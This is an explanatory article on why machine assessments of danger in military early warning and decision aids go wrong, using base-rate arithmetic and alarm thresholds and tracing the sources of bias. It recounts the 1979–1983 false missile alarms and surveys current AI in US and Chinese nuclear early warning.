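# Skewed machine assessments of danger: early warning, decision aids and autonomous navigation in the use of force

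## How a machine's estimate of danger becomes skewed

Armed forces and governments use machines to help judge whether something is dangerous, such as a rising missile, an unidentified aircraft, a man with a long object on his shoulder, or a ship outside its usual lane. People may then use force based on the machine's estimate. An assessment is skewed if it is wrong in a systematic direction or comes with more confidence than the evidence supports. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth and tend to cancel out over many cases, but the errors in skewed assessments do not.

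Three quite different kinds of system produce these estimates. An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers and staff that detect a possible attack and report it to those who may respond. The standard example is a satellite that detects the heat of missile engines, together with the officers on the ground who read its signals. A decision aid is software that sorts data and gives people a warning, classification, ranking or recommendation, such as a program that marks every truck in drone video. Much of the literature uses the term "AI decision support system", or AI-DSS. Autonomous navigation means that a vehicle finds its position, chooses its path and avoids obstacles without continuous human steering. An uncrewed patrol boat does this when it follows satellite signals along a coast and turns away from fishing vessels. The boat has to classify what lies ahead, and an error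 in its estimated position may also take it to a place where another country's sensors classify it as a threat.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the usual term but point out that the word "support" presupposes a benefit, when in many cases the software seems to diminish the human role. The label "AI" is a problem too. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that an objection to one type of military system often doesn't apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean. That seems right for skew in particular, since a warning computer that applies fixed rules about speed and trajectory will go wrong in different ways from a program that learned to recognise faces from photographs.

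### From the sensor to the use of force

Suppose a drone's camera films a vehicle on a road. Software compares the shapes in the image with rules or stored examples and assigns a class, such as "armoured fighting vehicle". A screen shows the class to an operator, perhaps with a percentage beside it. The operator and a commander weigh it against what else they know, and the commander decides whether to order a strike. A missile warning follows much the same path from sensor to classification, display, human judgement and force, but the time available ranges from weeks for a planned strike to seconds for some air defence.

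Decision aids automate different amounts of this path. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them by function into description, prediction and prescription. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), opens with observations by the ICRC that illustrate the difference. A descriptive tool identifies only the class of a vehicle. A tool that does more reports with 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The second output depends on assumptions about whose vehicle it is and what its crew intends. Sensors can't measure intent, so software can only infer it from things they do measure, such as direction, speed and place of departure.

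Military writers often describe the same path as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, after the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Wood and colleagues say decision aids contribute mainly in the first half of the loop, where they turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and after that in ranking options. If one system does all of this in a single pass, the people who used to check each step can only approve or reject one output. An early error then carries through to the later steps. In Holland Michel's example, a map that shows a civilian building in the wrong place distorts all the later analysis of that area.

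A machine's estimate of danger may inform a government's decision whether to use force at all, or a commander's decision whom or what to strike in a war already under way. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, complain that scholars and policymakers have concentrated on the choice of targets and neglected the resort to force, to which different law applies. They describe two ways machines could affect the decision to resort to force. In automated self-defence, a government in effect lets a machine start hostilities in a specific setting, for example by responding automatically to a cyber attack. In decision support, software supplies predictions or recommendations, but human leaders still decide.

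The distinction matters because skew is easier to check when there are many cases. In a long war, a system for target nomination (proposing a person, object or place for attack, before a commander approves it) may produce thousands of proposals, and people can in principle check a sample. Decisions to start a war are few, and a warning system may run for decades without a real attack occurring. Nadibaidze and colleagues list early warning among the strategic uses of decision aids, but as of September 2024 they found few public details of any strategic use. Most reported cases concerned operations and tactics.

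### Base rates: why a good sensor can be wrong most of the time

A system can err by reporting a danger that does not exist (a false alarm, or false positive) or by failing to report a real one (a miss, or false negative). How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how often the system makes each error and on a factor outside the machine, the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system examines. The base rate is easy to overlook, and an estimate that omits it can be off by a factor of a thousand.

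An invented sensor shows this. It detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 watch periods. Let an attack occur in 1 of 10 million periods. Over 10 billion periods there are then 1,000 attacks, and the sensor catches 999 of them. Nearly all the other periods are quiet, and in those it raises about 1 million false alarms. So 999 out of roughly 1,001,000 alarms are real, or about 0.1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

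P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.0000001) / (0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.001

If a watch period lasts an hour, this sensor produces a false alarm only about once every fourteen months. Almost all of its alarms are still false, because attacks are much rarer than errors.

If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 periods, an alarm from the same sensor is right about 50% of the time. Over 10 million periods there are again 1,000 attacks and 999 detections, but only about 1,000 false alarms. Better detection would hardly help in peacetime, since raising the detection rate from 99.9% to 100% adds only one true alarm per 1,000 attacks. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the share of peacetime alarms that are right from 0.1% to about 1%, and confirmation by a second, independent kind of sensor can raise it much further.

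The 50% figure is uncertain because it depends on someone's estimate that the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, and there is no table of frequencies for surprise attacks. A crisis may also make the sensor less accurate, because there are more exercises, aircraft in the air and jamming. If false alarms rise to 1 in 1,000 periods in the same crisis, an alarm is right about 9% of the time. An officer who raises the estimated chance of attack but still uses the peacetime false-alarm rate will trust the alarm far too much.

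### The alarm threshold

Most warning systems do not put every faint signal in front of an officer. They raise an alarm when the estimated probability of danger, p, passes a set value, the alarm threshold. To find a sensible threshold, let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct outcomes cost nothing. Raising the alarm then costs (1 − p) × F on average, and staying silent costs p × M. The alarm is the cheaper course when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above

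p* = F / (F + M)

A designer who weights misses 99 times as heavily as false alarms gets p* = 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The system will then raise an alarm even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong. This may be a deliberate choice rather than a defect. If the alarm only makes a crew look at a second screen, a false alarm does very little harm, while an undetected attack may destroy a city, so even 99 to 1 could be too low a ratio. By the same reasoning, the invented sensor's peacetime alarm, with its 0.1% chance of being right, is worth raising only if a miss is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

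Even when the underlying estimate is accurate, an alarm can mislead people who use it for a different action from the one it was set for. F is the harm done by whatever they do in response to a false alarm. If they fire, F may be the loss of an airliner full of passengers or a war begun by mistake, so the threshold has to be higher. A commander who considers it nine times worse to kill a civilian than to let a fighter escape should want a 90% probability that the target is a fighter before striking. An alarm that sounds at 1% is a good reason to look but a very poor reason to shoot, and an operator whose screen shows only the word "threat" cannot tell whether the alarm justifies looking or shooting.

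The formula requires all the costs to be measured on one scale, which is hard when one of them is nuclear war. It also treats each alarm as a separate event, whereas Holland Michel notes that even a single faulty output makes operators more likely to disregard later ones. That lost trust is part of the cost of a false alarm, but F omits it unless the designer adds it.

### Where skew enters

Someone can write down and defend the choice of a threshold, but much of the skew in machine assessments has less visible origins. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, trace bias from the assembly of data through design and development to use and later review. Preexisting bias comes from society and is in the data before development begins. Technical bias arises from developers' constraints and choices. Emergent bias appears only in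 use, when particular people work with the system in a particular setting. Bode and Bhila focus mostly on groups of people whom a system treats worse than others, and they object to the purely technical view that every AI system is "biased" because it gives some inputs more weight. Holland Michel uses a broader notion of bias as a systematic mismatch between the conditions of use and the conditions for which the designers built and tested the system. His version also covers missiles and ships, so it suits the present subject better, though it could obscure the fact that some errors fall on the same people every time.

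Sensors are the first source of skew, and their output tends to be taken as fact in later stages. Satellite positioning gives an area rather than an exact point. In the early part of the 2003 Iraq war, the coordinates that US forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within 100 metres, according to a Human Rights Watch investigation cited by Holland Michel. A camera that cannot see through a roof records no people in the house, and an analyst may conclude that the house is empty. Combining several sources can expose such errors, but it can also add them together.

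Training data matter only for systems that learn. A rule-based missile-warning tool applies a few criteria that people wrote and can read, such as size, altitude, speed and trajectory. A learned one scores an object by its similarity to thousands or millions of labelled examples, and its assumptions are held in millions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote down. Bode and Bhila highlight class imbalance, the tendency of such systems to recognise rare categories, which in warning systems means attacks, less well than common ones. Developers can add synthetic examples to make up the shortage, but the system will then be overconfident that an attack is under way unless someone corrects its scores for the real base rate. If half the training examples are attacks, a signal as informative as the invented sensor's alarm would score 99.99%, even though the true chance of attack in peacetime would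 still be 0.1%.

Labels and proxies contain human judgements that later look like measurements. A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for something nobody can measure, such as membership of an armed group. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly used phone records from Pakistan to score people by their travel, contacts and daily routine, to find couriers for terrorist organisations. Holland Michel recounts that it gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to Al Qaeda than it gave many actual members. Reporters who cover armed groups travel to the same places and talk to the same people as members do. The score measured similarity in behaviour, and treating it as a probability of membership was an assumption. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that such scores were probably only one part of how US agencies identified targets.

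Carrying a weapon is an equally doubtful proxy, since hunters and police officers carry weapons too, and a photographer's equipment can look like one. In Gaza in December 2008, decision makers approved an airstrike on civilians after mistaking their oxygen tanks for rockets. People made that mistake without a learned classifier, but a program that learns from such labels would repeat it. Bode and Bhila have a similar worry about counter-terrorism data, that a system will equate devout Muslims with extremists if the people who label its examples do.

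The threshold is one of several settings that people choose shortly before use, and any of them can be wrong for the situation. Before the 2015 US strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, operators failed to load the list of protected sites into the attacking aircraft's guidance system. According to Holland Michel, this contributed to the hospital being misidentified as a Taliban compound.

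Conditions also change after testing. A target-recognition system calibrated against one adversary's tactics and weapons will probably do worse against another's, and even small differences in how sensors collect data can worsen its performance. Holland Michel cites a December 2021 Defense One report on a US Air Force targeting program with a supposed success rate of 90% and a real one closer to 25%. If conditions change gradually, operators may not notice until the harm is done.

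A skewed assessment can also lead to deaths by underestimating danger, as can happen when a model leaves out the relevant hazard from the start. In June 2015 an airstrike on a car-bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software used to estimate harm to bystanders had given a low estimate because its model did not include secondary explosions. An official told investigators that knowing what the building contained should have made it unreasonable to rely on the estimate.

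Testing is least able to account for deliberate deception. An opponent can jam or imitate radio and satellite signals, plant false material online, or craft inputs that make a learned classifier fail in ways its operators cannot see. Zhou and Greipl, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in August 2024, observe that adversaries' efforts to deceive one another also make it hard to obtain representative training data. Error rates from a test range are measured when nobody is trying to cause errors, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 means very little against an opponent who can produce the signal at will.

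Even when the data are correct and the model is good, the display can mislead the operator. A confidence score measures how well something matches earlier patterns, which is an imperfect guide to whether it is true this time. A single number also cannot convey both uncertainty about an object's position and uncertainty about its speed, because the two are different in kind. Showing everything may not solve this, since an overloaded operator may make worse decisions than one with less information. How much the skew affects decisions depends partly on whether people rely on the output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when it is right (algorithm aversion).

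Feedback from earlier decisions can make the skew worse over time. Suppose that in each of two districts, 1 person in 100 is a fighter. Analysts examine 900 people in the first district and find nine fighters, then examine 100 in the second and find one. A system that learns from the raw counts will rate the first district as nine times as dangerous, and the analysts will send more surveillance there. Bode and Bhila describe this kind of self-reinforcing bias and argue that review after use could in principle catch it. Without that review, the biased outputs become data for the next round of decisions. Bode and Bhila also cite evidence that people who have worked with a biased system may keep reproducing its bias after they stop using it. Early warning of nuclear attack has almost the opposite problem, because there are false alarms to learn from but no real attacks.

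### The case for decision aids

People without decision aids also misjudge danger, usually with less evidence available to them. An air-defence crew is too small to search the whole sky by eye, so some automatic detection is almost unavoidable. Software does not tire, and a rule-based tool gives the same answer to the same input. Holland Michel lists better, quicker and more consistent decisions as the perceived benefits that armed forces expect, and he cites one experiment that cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

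The same search through data can protect people. Zhou and Greipl suggest that decision aids could gather information from open sources about where civilians are, recommend weapons that do less incidental harm, and recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and other protected sites. They complain that hardly anyone builds decision aids specifically to protect civilians, and say it is unclear whether armed forces are investing enough in the data. Erskine and Miller see an obvious attraction in software that could inform the decision to go to war by finding patterns no analyst would notice. They point to reports that contractors working with US special forces have already tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. All these benefits are limited if the policy behind the system is bad, and Zhou and Greipl warn that a decision aid used under an unlawful targeting policy may only spread the harm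 faster.

Another argument for these systems is that they save time. If software does in minutes what took analysts hours, a commander could use the time saved to check the result, look for civilians or wait. The ICRC notes that deliberately slowing down, which US Army guidance calls "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. But commanders may not use the time this way. Nadibaidze and colleagues find that armed forces want these systems so that they can observe, decide and act faster, and in a campaign against many targets the hours saved can go into more strikes. The argument looks stronger for missile warning, where the missile's flight time sets the deadline and faster analysis gives the person who has to decide whether the attack is real more time.

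## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

In 1979 a missile from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would have taken less. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites detected the heat of both kinds of missile's burning motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles some minutes later. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor, relying on different physical effects, must confirm an attack warning.

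Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent data directly to all four posts, while the older radars reported only to NORAD.

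Officers assessed a doubtful signal in up to three stages. A missile display conference linked the duty officers. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 the duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 on detections that possibly threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever been held. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, as the base rate would lead one to expect.

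One of the four cases shows that a machine can report high confidence in a false warning. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to the White House aide Odom's memorandum *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

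### November 1979: a test attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers falsely showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America, and the same picture appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that a test scenario of a mass attack had entered the live warning display (in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was spurious, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and that the radars were tracking no missiles. They dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

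Engineers were using NORAD's new computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow passed into the regular display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The collection describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape as a distortion. The U.S. Space Force adds that the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system. Nobody established exactly how the data crossed over. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that his staff could not replicate the precise failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm the Air Force paid $16 million for a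 separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

Ten fighters took off during the alarm. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft or other nuclear forces had gone on alert. His account is much closer to the event, but he was also suggesting points to stress to Congress and the press.

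The accounts also conflict over timing. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown described nearly the opposite, and NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The headline may be a mistake, or NORAD may have been slower than Brown reported.

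The best-known story about this alarm is also doubtful. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. But Odom's memoranda show that he took part in night-time warning calls on 3 October 1979 and 3 June 1980, so the story may be about a different alarm or combine several.

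The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm or heard of it from his intelligence services, and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the concern was reasonable. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

### June 1980: a faulty circuit

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980),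 the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, but the Pentagon's senior watch officer held it on the ground.

Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing significantly different things. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that a small version of the same fault had already occurred on 28 May.

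NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to check that the lines were open. It had the format of a real attack message, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A faulty 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. Because the counts were normally zero, any error in them looked like an attack. In this sense, the design of the message was skewed towards alarm before the circuit failed. NORAD's staff had no display of what their computers were sending, so they could see nothing wrong when SAC called.

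Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and at 3:38 p.m. SAC and the Pentagon again saw missiles on their displays. Crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but according to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers kept the response below that level. Hart and Goldwater do not count it as one either. The diagnosis is slightly less certain than most retellings suggest, because Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, presumably ones run after 6 June.

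Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irrevocable step. Starting bomber engines was a minor precaution with a low alarm threshold, while launching a nuclear attack needed many further decisions by senior leaders. Their conclusion seems right but incomplete. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might raise their own, which could start a chain reaction. A US defence official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

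Some of the response also continued after the judgement that there was no attack should have stopped it. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference on 3 June largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But convening it automatically set off preparations at Pacific Command, whose airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat and stayed up for several hours. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" and wondered whether stray data could have kept the officers from recognising a real attack that came just after it.

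According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials drew too much comfort from these outcomes. He says officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since a Soviet submarine exercise on 15 March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference when one of four real missiles at first seemed as if it might reach the United States.

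After June, NORAD changed the filler message's format, added software to check outgoing messages against the data that went into them, and installed a display of what it was sending. During a review of the whole system, the command posts also kept a secure telephone line open so that staff at one post could correct false computer data at another. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These were good repairs for those faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

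Odom wanted less to depend on a correct warning. In his June 1980 memorandum, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged an outside inquiry and forces that could survive a very large attack. The president could then respond at a time of his choosing instead of "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". In the threshold formula, Odom's proposal reduces the harm from waiting for more evidence, which better sensors cannot do.

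### September 1983: the alarm at Serpukhov-15

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is much less well documented. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) and *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) retell it briefly and cite no Soviet technical record. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow that received data from the Oko warning satellites. His screen flashed "launch", a siren sounded, and the computer reported five American intercontinental missiles at its highest level of confidence. Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' false warning. Neither account gives the length of the alarm or the reaction at headquarters, so it remains unclear how far the alarm travelled beyond Petrov's call.

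Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The small number was good evidence of a false alarm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an alarm is right about 50% of the time, as in the previous section's crisis example, and that so few missiles would appear in 1 in 100 real attacks and half of all false alarms. Seeing five missiles then cuts the chance of a real attack from 50% to about 2%. The 1 in 100 is a weak assumption because it depends on a Soviet officer's idea of American war plans. A small strike on the Soviet leadership, or an accidental launch, would have looked much like what he saw.

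Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new and relatively untested, so its false-alarm rate was uncertain and probably high. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the probability that an alarm during a crisis signals a real attack starts at 9% and falls to about 0.2% after accounting for the small number of missiles. Petrov could see without calculation that the computer's "highest confidence" could not show whether the attack was real. Like other confidence scores, it measured only how well the data matched a pattern, and the software had not processed this particular sunlight before.

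Many retellings add that Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The evidence for this third reason is weaker, because Messmer mentions only the number of missiles and the untested system, and Nazir and Imtiaz credit his knowledge of how the satellites could fail. The lack of radar confirmation would also have been weak evidence at first. A radar cannot track a missile until it rises above the horizon, which takes many minutes for missiles from the other side of the world, and until then the radar shows nothing even if an attack has begun. If the radars had still shown nothing once missiles should have been in view, that would have been very strong evidence against an attack.

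Messmer writes that Petrov "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation", and Nazir and Imtiaz say, without offering evidence, that in the tense climate of 1983 a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain". According to the accounts, Petrov was the officer on duty, received a warning of five missiles, judged it false and declined to pass it on as an attack. To conclude that he alone prevented a war, one would also have to know that his superiors would have believed the warning, that the absence of missiles on radar would not have changed their minds, and that the Soviet leaders would have ordered a launch. Even Perimeter, the semi-automatic launch system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s, reportedly required conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Petrov very probably removed a real risk of war, but nobody has shown how large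 it was.

Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in Colorado in 1979. The test scenario imitated the mass attack that NORAD's officers expected, so asking whether the picture was plausible would have made them more inclined to believe it. The only sign of the error was that the sensors had detected no missiles.

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology works because different types of sensor tend to give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble the heat of a rocket motor, but it gives a radar nothing solid to track. A radar can track a spent rocket body, but the body has no burning motor for a heat sensor to detect.

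In peacetime only about 0.1% of the alarms from the previous section's invented sensor are real. Add a second sensor of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first's, and count only alarms that both raise:

P(attack | both alarms) = (0.999² × 0.0000001) / (0.999² × 0.0000001 + 0.0001² × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.91

Over 10 billion periods there are 1,000 attacks, and both sensors detect 998 of them. The first sensor still gives about 1 million false alarms, but the second repeats only 1 in 10,000 of those, or 100. So 998 of 1,098 joint alarms are real, about 91%. Requiring both sensors to agree misses one more attack per 1,000 than using the first sensor alone.

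A second sensor that detects nothing is just as informative, provided that it is working and has had time to detect the missile. In the crisis example, this lowers the chance of an attack from about 50% to about 0.1%. Officers drew roughly this inference in 1979 and 1980, when data from NORAD's computers showed an attack and the satellites and radars did not.

This result depends almost entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, there are about 500,000 joint false alarms against the same 998 detections, and a joint alarm is right only about 0.2% of the time. Even if the two share just 1% of their false alarms, a joint alarm is right only about 9% of the time. This share is hard to measure in advance. If a watch period lasts an hour, two independent sensors would give a joint false alarm about once in 11,000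 years, so a few years of testing without one provides very little evidence about whether they are independent.

Reports from two good sensors can also lose their independence after they leave the sensors. In November 1979 the attack appeared on screens at several command posts, but this was not independent confirmation because the screens all showed the same test data. If the engineers had fed simulated detections into both the satellite and the radar displays, the check that ended the alarm would have failed. That check depended on direct lines from the sensors, which were incomplete because the older radars reported only through NORAD.

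The 1980 fault was easier to spot because it was random and sent different numbers to different posts, which gave the officers two of their three reasons to doubt the warning. A software error that showed every post the same orderly attack would have removed both reasons. GAO complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts did not process data identically. Conflicting displays could waste minutes in a real attack, but computers that run the same program on the same data will also make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds almost no evidence that a warning is correct.

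### Rules, circuits and learned systems

None of these systems used machine learning. The American satellites compared heat signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and the faults of 1979 and 1980 occurred in data handling after the sensors had correctly detected nothing. Base rates and shared errors affect how far any alarm can be trusted, however a machine produces it. States now adding AI to warning systems will still need to keep test data away from live displays and show staff what their computers are sending to others.

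The ways officers caught these errors carry over less well to learned systems. The random 2s in the 1980 table look wrong to anyone who knows what an attack should look like. A learned system is more likely to produce a false picture that resembles its training examples, so its errors would probably look more like the 1979 scenario than the random numbers of 1980. Messmer contrasts rule-based systems, whose decisions people can replicate, with neural networks, whose decisions they often cannot replicate or explain. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, since Hartinger's investigators could not replicate the 1979 failure either.

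A clearer difference is that a learned classifier can be harder to repair. NORAD could replace a circuit and change the format of a message. When a learned classifier mistakes an unusual cloud for a missile, there may be no single part to replace, and Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to retrain it on. If the same program also merges satellite and radar data before an officer sees either, the officer can't compare the two, which is how the American false alarms were exposed.

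## AI in nuclear early warning today

Governments keep the details of nuclear early warning secret, so there is little public evidence about how it uses AI. Much of the writing on the subject also does not distinguish between systems in service, development contracts, officials' hopes and outsiders' guesses, though some of these deserve much more trust than others.

### The United States, China and Russia

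The United States probably already has some simple AI in its warning sensors, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. The US nuclear command system has over 200 components, and the memo does not name the sensors or describe their software. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the US Joint Staff, writes in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. Some of that may be ordinary rule-based software. People still interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026).

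The clearest case of funded development is a 2024 contract under which the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi says the software would help if it succeeds, so it is unclear whether the Space Force uses it.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. It wants software that combines satellite imagery, radar, live video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats and issues alerts with confidence scores. These alerts may go to an analyst or into "automated workflows". Agahi treats the project as an example of AI for nuclear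 warning, but the office does not describe it that way. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes it as part of ordinary missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce Patriot interceptors. The Pentagon could later use such software for nuclear warning, but this is speculation, and companies have so far only been invited to propose the product.

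Officials describe broader and vaguer plans. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, says the Pentagon is integrating AI, among other things, as it modernises its nuclear forces, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that the command was "exploring all possible technologies" for nuclear command, and that researchers also had to map the cascading risks.

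Analysts disagree about how far AI has moved into nuclear systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), said nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Isabelle Williams, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, calls AI's potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Williams includes intelligence, targeting and cyber tools that could influence a nuclear decision, while Scharre and Depp mean nuclear operations themselves.

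Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the systems that seem to use AI for decisions and situational awareness. She relies largely on technical, media and industry reports because China publishes so little. In a November 2025 white paper, China set the goal of better strategic early warning and "rapid response" but gave little detail about how it would achieve this.

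The evidence on Russia is weaker still. Most of it concerns Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic launch system, which Long describes as a way for leaders to delegate retaliation to an algorithm in advance. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, includes the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. That may explain why Russia would want more automation, but it isn't evidence that Russia uses machine learning to detect missiles.

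### China's early-warning counterstrike

An early-warning counterstrike is a nuclear retaliation that a state launches after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before any of them explodes. American writers usually call this launch on warning. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Launching early keeps the attack from destroying missiles in their silos, but the state must rely entirely on the warning being correct. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so launching on a false alarm would unintentionally break that promise.

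According to Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China has large radars and infrared satellites to detect intercontinental missiles in time for an early warning counterstrike. China therefore has both kinds of sensor needed for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom doubt that Chinese officers have to wait for both to agree.

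Chinese military writers value speed highly. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University treats rapid response and high alert as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force, and hardly mentions false alarms. In 2018 Saalman analysed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI and found that their writers worried mainly about missed attacks. More recently, a director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

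When Chinese researchers do discuss false alarms, they mostly propose technical fixes. One team combines several radar scans before declaring a detection, so that a single stray echo counts for less. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites and how software might suppress them. Others, including staff linked to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang, work on sensor fusion, which combines measurements from different sensors into one assessment. Several Chinese analysts expect AI in the sensors to improve the data, distinguish real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom infer that the armed forces prefer better software to a rule that would slow them down.

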